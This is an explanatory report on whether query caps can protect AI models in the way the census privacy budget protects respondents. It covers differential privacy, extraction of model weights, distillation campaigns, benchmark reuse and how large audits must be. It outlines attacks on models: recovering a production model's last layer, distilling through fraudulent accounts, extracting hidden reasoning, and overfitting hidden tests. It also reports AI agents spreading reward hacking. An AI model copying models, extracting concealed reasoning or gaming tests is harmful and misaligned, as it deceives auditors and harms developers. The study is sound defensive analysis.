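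The leaders also argued that balancing accuracy against confidentiality is a policy matter. Hart, who runs the nonprofit Data Foundation, told them from the floor that the choice of epsilon had been a policy decision presented as a technical one. This is a fair criticism of the 2020 arrangement, because a group of career executives chose an epsilon of 19.61, and statistical expertise can't determine how much exposure residents should accept.

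But the order also forbids a technique. Several statisticians at the conference replied that this is a technical decision for the agency's experts, even though favoring accuracy is a policy choice. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment. In PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five associations of researchers and data users predicted less privacy, less usable data, or both, and asked the Department to rescind the order.

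The ban doesn't guarantee better accuracy either, as the Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026). In the Bureau's test of its final 2020 settings, county populations were off by 1.75 people on average. Rounding them to the nearest ten produces an average error of 2.5. Rounding to the nearest five would be more accurate than the noise, with an average error of 1.2, but would hide less.

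Rounding has one advantage for users, a firm limit on the error, but it has a serious weakness as protection. Suppose an attacker knows of 14 residents in a block and wants to know whether a certain man is the 15th. If the agency rounds to the nearest ten, with fives going up, a count of 14 becomes 10 and a count of 15 becomes 20, so the attacker can tell from the published figure whether the man lives there. If the attacker had known of 11 residents, the figure would have been 10 either way and revealed nothing about the man. Rounding therefore protects him only at some counts, while noise leaves some doubt at all of them.

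Readers can sometimes recover a suppressed number by subtraction. If an agency reports 400 people in poverty in a county, and 250 and 130 in two of its three towns, anyone can work out that the third has 20. To hide that number, the agency must also hide a second town's. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, warns of cascading gaps as the same problem spreads through other tables.

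Both methods also lack a unit like epsilon for adding up the exposure from many tables. Bureau leaders said the law still forbids them to publish data that someone could use to reconstruct and identify individual responses. Hart notes that it is still unclear how they will measure that risk without formal privacy accounting.

### Delays, and less detail for small places

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, an annual source of local figures on income, housing, education and dozens of other topics. It had never had a privacy-loss budget, and in December 2022 the Bureau said the science did not yet exist to apply formal privacy to it comprehensively. But the Bureau had protected the survey's data in other ways that now counted as noise.

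On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the American Community Survey's one-year estimates while it looked for a method that complied with the order. A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to resolve the delay. A bulletin from the Census Bureau (2026) then set the release for 29 October, and the bureau's press kit, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026), gives the same date. That is seven weeks later in the year than the previous release, on 11 September 2025. The population thresholds stayed at 65,000 for the standard tables and 20,000 for a simplified set.

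Those thresholds exclude the places with the most to lose. In North Carolina, 59% of incorporated municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents. These municipalities rely on the survey's five-year estimates, which cover places of every size and normally come out in December. Quinterno, who coordinates the state's census data center, had predicted that the order would delay those estimates too. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027. The release will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year under the new rules. The five-year file for 2029 will be the first with no noise.

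The 2030 census is a harder case. The Bureau had planned it around noise, and it now intends to release new demonstration data in mid-2027. The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. According to Jarosz and colleagues, it had less detail on race, no voting-age population, and block data only for some areas. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, told NPR that he was "pretty sure" most political mapmakers would find a heavily coarsened file unusable. Jarosz and colleagues also describe leaked plans to drop race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 questionnaire, with the order given as a reason. If the Bureau did so, the data would be coarser from the point of collection.

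So far, the worst predictions have not come true. An anonymous employee told NPR that the order would end much of the Bureau's data production if it stayed in effect, but Bureau leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any product. But Michael Hawes of the Bureau, who chaired the conference session, said that consequences were unavoidable.

The order has changed who bears that burden. A small town that got a figure with noise in it under the 2020 budget may, under the new rules, get a figure for a larger area, or none. Researchers can still see detailed records inside the secure data centers, but they need special permission, and APDU doubts that rural communities can afford to use the centers. The Bureau still limits what it reveals, but it does so by publishing less detail and restricting access instead of adding noise.

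### Who could end the arrangement

The Bureau's committee controlled the budget, but the Department could ban the method itself with an internal order, without a vote in Congress or a finding that the noise had failed. The Public Trust Rule, a federal regulation that governs relations between statistical agencies and their parent departments, did not prevent this. In August, the Department also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*).

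The Department could not remove the duty of confidentiality, because a statute imposes it. An allocator of queries to an AI model could also be overruled if its powers rested only on a company's or a ministry's permission. But the committee's decisions held until the Bureau had published the whole 2020 census, and the order leaves those data in place, so the census example doesn't show that such an allocator is bound to fail.

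The order may not be permanent. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned both the order's rationale and the way the Department adopted it. A new administration could revoke it. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, 14 months before the census, but the Bureau plans to make its main design decisions in 2028.

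## Whether information drawn from a model adds up like privacy loss

A cap on queries can work like the census budget only if the loss from each query can be measured and added up. This is possible for only some of the secrets in an AI model. Queries might expose people whose details appear in the training data, help a competitor copy the model's weights or abilities, or give someone the knowledge to build a weapon. An audit also risks exposing the questions on the auditor's hidden test.

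### People in the training data

A developer can build differential privacy into a model while training it. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. At every step, the developer limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to the combined change. Composition then gives an epsilon for the whole training run.

Every answer the model later gives is post-processing of those weights, so answering queries causes no further privacy loss, as Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) point out in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. The developer has used the whole privacy-loss budget before the first customer queries the model. A cap on queries would add nothing to the guarantee, which already holds against someone who has the weights.

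Google trained a model this way and released it in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion. This epsilon can't be compared directly with the redistricting file's much higher 19.61, because the Bureau's figure covers one person's record, while Google's covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

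Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appeared in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. Someone whose address is on fifty web pages therefore gets much less from the guarantee than someone whose address is on one. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. By the usual rule for groups of records, seven copies of a sequence have a combined epsilon of up to 14.

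Google's researchers tested the model with about a million passages from its training data. They gave it 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did so, even approximately, whereas every ordinary version of Gemma they tested had memorised some passages.

The protection made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, and Google says it is about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that it also states more falsehoods than ordinary Gemma models.

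No larger model seems to have replaced VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses it as the example of a model with private pretraining. Sinha's talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) is about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

No developer appears to have trained a frontier model with this guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues give ordinary training an epsilon of infinity, because nothing in the process limits how much one example can change the probability of an answer. Choosing words partly at random, as chatbots do, doesn't set such a limit. A particular phone number might have almost no chance of appearing if one document is missing from the training data, and a high chance if it is there.

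An ordinary model may in fact leak very little, and fewer queries would probably leak less. But the bound on its privacy loss is infinite, so an allocator has no finite total to divide among ten auditors.

### Charging for each answer

A developer can also add the noise to the answers, an approach called private prediction. Usually the developer divides the private data among several models, has them vote on each token, and adds noise to the vote so that no single record can change it much. Each answer then uses up part of the total privacy loss allowed, which makes this the way of protecting training data that is most like the Bureau's budget.

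Even a short passage contains hundreds of tokens, and each one uses some of the privacy-loss budget. One earlier system, PMixED, divides a fixed budget among a planned number of tokens. As that number grows, each token gets a smaller share, and the system has to rely more on a public model that was not trained on the private data.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani reduced the amount of noise needed by adding it only where the models disagree. They made 128 overlapping selections from a collection of Wikipedia articles, with each record in half of them, and trained a copy of GPT-2-small, an old and small language model, on each selection. The secret is which selection is the real one. If all 128 models choose the same next token, that token reveals nothing about the secret and needs no noise. The total leakage is at most the budget per token times the number of tokens.

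At the strictest setting, an attacker who has seen a million tokens can correctly guess whether a given record was in the data at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model still kept 74% of what it had gained from the private data. In a separate comparison at the same length, PMixed kept no more than 3% of its possible gain.

But a million tokens is only a thousand long answers. By the same formula, the limit on the attacker's success rate rises to about 61% after 100 million tokens and passes 80% after a billion, so the guarantee would soon mean little for a busy service. The true leakage may be lower, since the researchers measured it at about 17% of the amount recorded in their accounts. This overestimate is much larger than those in the census accounts.

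They also found that a budget of this kind limits what a reader can infer about the data but doesn't stop memorised text from appearing, which people may expect it to do. They made some versions of the model memorise a planted string, then chose a budget at which an attacker could learn almost nothing about which records were in the data. The system still printed the string at about the same rate whether or not the real version had memorised it.

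### The model's weights and abilities

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, used the same kind of accounting to protect models, in this case small image classifiers, instead of the people in their data. They calculated each query's privacy loss from how much the answers of a group of up to 250 models differed. The user's computer had to solve a puzzle before the user could read the answer, and the puzzles became harder as the user's total privacy loss rose above that of a typical customer.

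This worked well against attackers who sent unsuitable pictures. An attacker who tried to copy a handwritten-digit classifier by sending it 10,000 unrelated photographs had to wait almost six hours instead of 74 seconds. But when an attacker sent real pictures of digits, each query scored about 0.26 units, the same as an ordinary customer's. He waited only eight extra seconds in total, and his copy was 99.5% accurate, as good as the original. The server also returned its answers without noise, so the score measured how unusual a query was and did not limit what anyone could learn.

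In one sense, the loss of a model's weights can be measured and summed. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000, a token carries at most 17 bits of information, and a 1,000-token answer carries at most 17,000 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, like the one in *Ring-Zero* (2026), takes up about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, at one byte per parameter. Copying those bits through the model's answers would require at least 8 trillion ÷ 17,000, or about 470 million answers. With VaultGemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the figure would be about 445 million.

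These bits add up as a budget requires, because k answers can never carry more than k × 17,000 of them. An auditor with 100,000 queries could get at most one part in 4,700 of the terabyte. In practice he would get far less, since text is predictable and most of an answer is about its subject and not about the weights. (The ceiling would be higher if the API also returned the probability of each token. An attacker who already had a similar model, or could compress the weights, would need fewer bits.)

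A competitor can build a model that does the same work without obtaining the exact weights, by training his own model on a modest number of good examples. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on step-by-step solutions written by commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.43% after training on questions and final answers alone. Some of the gain may come from learning how to set out an answer, because a starting score below 1% is low even for a small model. On a harder test, the step-by-step solutions raised the score from 1% to between 12% and 16%, and final answers alone raised it to 11%.

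*NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites experiments in which training on as few as 1,000 good solutions made a model much better at mathematics. If each solution were 5,000 tokens long, all 1,000 would contain at most 85 million bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the terabyte. So few examples can be enough because the student model has already learned a good deal from earlier training.

The number of examples is a poor guide too. In *Ring-Zero*, models trained on 100,000 of its solutions did better than models trained on 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), models received reasoning written by other models. Two recipients of similar ability benefited by different amounts, and some recipients gave a wrong answer even when the reasoning stated the right one. That experiment involved no training, but it suggests that an example's value depends on which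 model learns from it.

Epsilon's guarantee, by contrast, is the same whoever reads the table. Nobody seems to have found a comparable unit for what a student model gains, and *MISLEADER* (2025) notes that little theory exists on how defences change the risk of copying. An allocator could still ration answers or tokens, which might slow a copier down, but capping the total would not guarantee that nobody builds a rival model.

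### Dangerous knowledge

Someone trying to make a weapon may be missing a single step, and one answer that supplies it does more harm than a million answers about cooking.

A count of queries doesn't reflect that difference, and a count of bits may not either. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives an example in which the secret is a random 80-bit number. Program A prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last 11 bits.

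| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average leakage | about 10.2 bits | 11 bits |
| Attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try | at least 1 in 8 | 1 in 590 billion billion |

A leaks slightly less than B by the standard measure in information theory. But A reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while B always leaves 69 bits unknown.

Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing correctly in one try. More recent work, including *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), uses a more general measure, the most an attacker can expect to gain by acting on what they have learned. To apply this measure to an AI model, someone would have to specify what attackers want and what they already know.

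*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves a form of composition for language models. What a set of answers reveals about a forbidden question is at most the sum of what each reveals alone, plus a term for the connections between them. To use this bound, the developer must first list the forbidden questions and estimate the most that any answer could reveal about each. The paper also proves that enforcing such a limit makes the model less useful to honest users, because the same facts often serve both good and bad purposes.

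Harm also depends on who receives the answer. The census budget did not need to account for this, because anyone can read a published table. An auditor who tests whether a model would help with a biological weapon has to ask dangerous questions, so a budget weighted by harm would run out faster for the auditor than for almost any customer, even though the answers harm nobody if the auditor keeps them secure.

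### The auditor's test questions

With a hidden test, the auditor holds the confidential data and the developer asks for results. A developer might submit a model, see its score, adjust the model and submit it again. After enough rounds, a high score may mean only that the model suits those particular questions.

Exploiting this takes little skill. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers and sees the exact score of each. The developer flips every answer in the sets that scored below half, then takes a majority vote of all the sets on each question. The combined answers should score about 79% on the hidden test and 50% on any new one. The answer key is a list of secret bits and every score is a count based on them, so the test has the same weakness that Dinur and Nissim found in databases.

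Differential privacy is a remedy here too. The records to hide are the test questions, and the population is all the questions the auditor might have asked. If no single question can affect the published scores much, a developer that tunes its model to those scores can't fit it closely to the test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this into a method called the reusable holdout. It needs two sets of questions, a practice set that the developer can see and a hidden set that it can't. For each new version of the model, the auditor does the following:

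1. Compare the version's score on the practice set with its score on the hidden set.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, such as one percentage point plus some random noise, report the practice score. The developer already knew it, and learns only that the two scores are close.
3. If the gap is larger, report the hidden score with Laplace noise, and deduct one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

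They proved that with n hidden questions, the reported scores can stay accurate for a number of versions that grows exponentially with n, provided that B, the number of answers that draw on the hidden scores, grows more slowly than n². The auditor counts only answers that reveal something against the budget, so an honest developer whose practice scores hold up on the hidden questions can keep asking almost indefinitely. A plain cap on queries would cut off the honest developer at the same point as one that was gaming the test.

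The proof is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for choosing the size of a real test. The table gives the number of questions needed to test 100 versions of a model, with 99% confidence that no result is off by more than 5 percentage points. The last row uses the formula for the reusable holdout, and the others use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average.

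| What the auditor does | Hidden questions needed |
|---|---|
| Reports exact scores, but the developer fixes all 100 versions before seeing any | about 2,000 |
| Reports only "fail" until a version passes, then retires the test | about 1,800 |
| Writes a new test for every version | about 200,000 |
| Uses the reusable holdout with B = 10 | about 65 million |

Dwork and colleagues preferred simple constants to tight ones, so the reusable holdout probably needs far fewer questions than their proof requires. Going by the proof alone, though, an auditor would do better to write a new test each time.

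Reporting only "fail" reveals so little because the developer could have predicted every message it received up to the first pass, and so could have written all 100 versions in advance. (The guarantee in that row is only that no version truly more than 5 points below the pass mark will pass.) Dwork and colleagues use a similar argument for a second method, which limits how many times the auditor may give the less common of two answers.

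Safety audits usually produce more than one score, which means a test can be reused fewer times. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that report only the best result so far. The number of hidden questions has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions if there is a single overall score, but with the square root if there are enough separate criteria. The number of criteria needed is small, since it grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies the logarithm by 1.5 and the square root by ten.

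They also attacked four existing benchmarks for language models. Their program submitted thousands of random combinations of two models, each sending some questions to one model and the rest to the other. It then used the leaderboard's feedback to build a final combination by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for any submission that no earlier one had matched on every task, the final combination came first on the hidden test but not on fresh questions in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

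These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. They cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little sign of it. But developers have strong commercial reasons to do well on tests, and an auditor who publishes separate results for cyberattacks, biology and deception gives them more information they can use to raise their scores than one who publishes a single verdict.

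All of these guarantees cover the scores and assume that the developer never sees the hidden questions. An auditor who sends the questions through the developer's API reveals them on the first run, because the developer's transcripts store queries and answers. To keep a test reusable, the auditor has to run the model somewhere the developer can't read the prompts.

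## What large-scale querying has taken from deployed models

Outsiders have used ordinary commercial access to take both a small part of some AI models' weights and many millions of answers for training rival models. Researchers took the weights in 2024, and providers then changed their interfaces. Outsiders are still collecting answers, and most of the public evidence about this comes from the companies whose models were targeted.

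### One layer of the weights

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. This layer turns a model's internal state into a score for every token it could produce next. They also learned how many numbers make up that state (1,024 in ada and 2,048 in babbage), which gives a rough idea of a model's size. They extracted only this number for gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

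OpenAI approved the extraction in advance, and the team later deleted the data. The attack relied on API features that gave users more than text, such as the probabilities of the most likely tokens. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make such attacks harder. A cap on queries would have had to be very low to stop an attack that cost $20, so it made more sense to change what users could learn from each answer.

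Nobody appears to have recovered a second layer this way. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this to the limits of what an outsider can observe through an API, not to a technique that researchers have yet to find.

### Millions of answers

Distillation needs only the text of a model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, first in a June letter to two senators, described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and again in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

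| Accused company | When | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | over 150,000 | included in the total below |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | over 13 million | included in the total below |
| All three together | Reported February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
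| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 on the busiest day |

Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

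The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell inside the later period, the later figure includes more than 120 million that the letter didn't count. Either Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled after early June, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed, in which case even the developer's own count was far too low for weeks.

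Other developers report the same problem in less detail. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. They say Z.AI alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

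The advisory supports the claim that several developers were targets, but its details need some care because the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

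Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, because the evidence is in its private logs. The company has commercial reasons to publicise copying by competitors, and it uses these cases to argue for export controls on chips. Its counts cover only traffic it noticed and judged illicit, so the true total could be higher, or lower if it misjudged some customers. A developer's count of the answers that left its servers also doesn't show how much they improved somebody else's model.

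### How much the answers are worth

The dispute centres on that last gap. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, warned in April that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the leading American developers add the safety concern that a copy can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a budget that counted dangerous questions more heavily would miss part of the danger, because questions about ordinary mathematics or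 programming could also help a model acquire those abilities.

The three agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is better evidence of how much the companies wanted the answers than of how much they gained from them.

Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said public information does not show how much this helps them, and she thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. In her account, distillation mostly supplies training data, one of several things a developer needs, and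 can't steal a whole model.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from a frontier model are a good way to start teaching another model to reason, but calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese AI progress. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu predicts that losing access to distillation would temporarily set back some developers, and would hurt the independent ones more than the big technology companies.

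DeepSeek is the sceptics' best example. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek still had 150,000 exchanges, and as few as 1,000 good solutions have made a model much better at mathematics, as the previous section described. The count also leaves out exchanges with the GPT, Gemini and Grok models that the agencies say DeepSeek used.

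A better test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, though others could run smaller versions. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to study whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities before Congress adds stronger restrictions. An allocator would need the same information to judge how much protection a developer would gain by cutting a total from 100 million exchanges to 10 million.

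### Theft, abuse or ordinary practice

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, objects to the phrase "distillation attack". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he calls distillation an industry standard and says that his team's Olmo models were trained partly on the output of closed ones. He also quotes Elon Musk's testimony in a recent trial that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert considers the wrongdoing to be the use of false identities and of prompts that trick a model into revealing reasoning its developer meant to hide. He fears that a campaign against distillation in general would mostly harm American academics and small companies.

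*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the Chinese industry expert Tian Feng, who also calls distillation a widely used technique and describes the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

The opposing view is that the campaigns are theft and that the penalties are too weak. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that companies break the terms of service because they lose almost nothing compared with what they gain. It suggests trade restrictions and sanctions. It also concedes that people disagree about how serious the threat is, and that treating a model's abilities as a trade secret would be a new reading of the law.

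Sokhansanj doubts that the law would apply that broadly. Copyright doesn't protect text that no human wrote. A distiller doesn't copy a patented method just by reading answers. Trade secret law protects only secrets, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. He accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but said in July that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic reported that one company had sent over 12,000 test requests to find ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. It's unclear whether a court would consider that enough.

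Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Breaking a provider's terms of service does not usually violate the Act, but using false accounts to regain access after the provider has cut it off might. By the same reasoning, a query cap would have stronger legal support if the provider blocked users who reached it than if it only wrote the limit into a contract.

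### Why a limit on each account fails

The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. The accounts in the June letter averaged about 1,150 over 45 days, or 26 a day, which many people who use a chatbot at work would exceed. Some accounts must have been much busier than the average, but if the provider set a limit per account, an operator could spread the exchanges more evenly. If the provider then halved the limit, the operator could make up for it by doubling the number of accounts.

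Operators can get those accounts from commercial proxy services, which resell access to people the developers exclude. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account doesn't reliably correspond to one company.

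Identity checks offer limited protection. Lawfare describes intermediaries who forge identity documents and, if that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person checks. Their customers include students, professors and software developers, so the market would probably continue without the AI companies' business.

The Census Bureau didn't have this problem, because its budget didn't depend on who read the tables. A limit on total queries to a model would likewise hold however many accounts an operator opened, provided every route to the model counted towards it. But the limit would have to be very low to stop copying. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's operation would have collected 1,000 answers in about half a minute. A high limit would leave the distiller plenty of answers, and if the provider served requests in order of arrival, fraudulent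 accounts could use it up before honest customers got their share.

A distiller may not need to send any queries itself. Anthropic says some proxy operators save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI developers, often without the customers' knowledge. A cap would count those queries against the ordinary users who sent them. Distillers also use several American models at once, and the agencies say the distillers spread their requests across providers to avoid detection. A cap at one company would not limit queries to its competitors' models.

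### Auditors' share of the traffic

All of this traffic went through commercial access. Some of the accused companies can even buy access lawfully. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, the Financial Times reported in July, according to a Taiwanese news outlet's summary, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). (Anthropic does not sell to such subsidiaries.)

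No developer appears to have published auditors' share of its traffic, so the reduction in leakage from capping their queries can't be calculated. For a model already on sale, the reduction is probably tiny. If ten auditors each sent 100,000 queries, their combined million would equal about eight hours of Alibaba's traffic at its peak. Auditors would have to send an enormous number of queries to account for much of the total.

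The balance could be different for a model that few outsiders can use, because auditors might make a large share of the outside queries. If they can read the model's hidden reasoning, each answer could also be worth more to a copier. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Privileged access also attracts impostors. In February, Anthropic named security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups as the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It responded by tightening its identity checks, which do more against impostors than a query cap that applies equally to real researchers.

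Toner told the Senate that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She thinks most of what the public needs to know, such as safety test results, overlaps little with trade secrets. She suggests that auditors could work with sensitive material inside the company's facilities under a confidentiality agreement.

Defences against distillation can also interfere with an audit. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for many repetitive prompts about a narrow subject, and an auditor who tests thousands of variations of one dangerous request produces much the same pattern. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that distillers' methods also have harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. The three US agencies nevertheless advise developers to alter their answers subtly for suspected distillers. The Next Web notes that the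 agencies also advise informing legitimate researchers, but that any customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. An auditor flagged by mistake could therefore publish wrong results about the model.

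## How many queries an audit needs

A cap would have to leave auditors enough queries to reach a conclusion. Auditors often want to establish that a model almost never does some dangerous thing, and this takes more testing the rarer the behaviour is.

### Ruling out a rare failure

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model fails less often than some rate p, where a failure might be giving usable instructions for a nerve agent. If the true rate were exactly p, the model would pass one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Once that probability has fallen to 5%, a clean record gives the auditor 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

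n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Doctors call this the rule of three. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they use such limits for complications that have not yet occurred.

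An audit of three million trials would need almost as many queries as the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, so a cap low enough to stop that campaign could also stop the audit. Much smaller audits face the same conflict, because as few as 1,000 good answers can help someone copy a model, while an auditor needs 3,000 trials just to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

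*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to check that a provider runs the model it sells, and points out that the number of trials needed doesn't depend on how busy the model is. But rare failures happen more often on a busy model. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces 1,000 failures daily. An unreliable test increases the number of trials needed. In the paper's example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches only 1% of the cheating, so the auditor needs about 3,000 trials, compared with 29 for a perfect test.

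Public test sets are too small for the lower rows of the table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model that refused all 2,100 could still fail as often as once in 701 prompts. Another set has 313 prompts, and a model that fails once in 1,000 would get through it without a failure 73% of the time.

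### When trials are not independent

The rule assumes independent trials that resemble the requests the model will receive in use. Developers' published results often don't meet these assumptions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that each allowed 30 attempts. An auditor can't enter 30 attempts at one task in the formula as 30 trials, because they are mostly evidence about that task. If a developer reports a 0% failure rate without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate how high the true rate might be.

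Trials are harder to count when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 AI agents, some in networks of 256. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A network of 256 such agents is therefore equivalent to more than one independent trial, but far fewer than 256.

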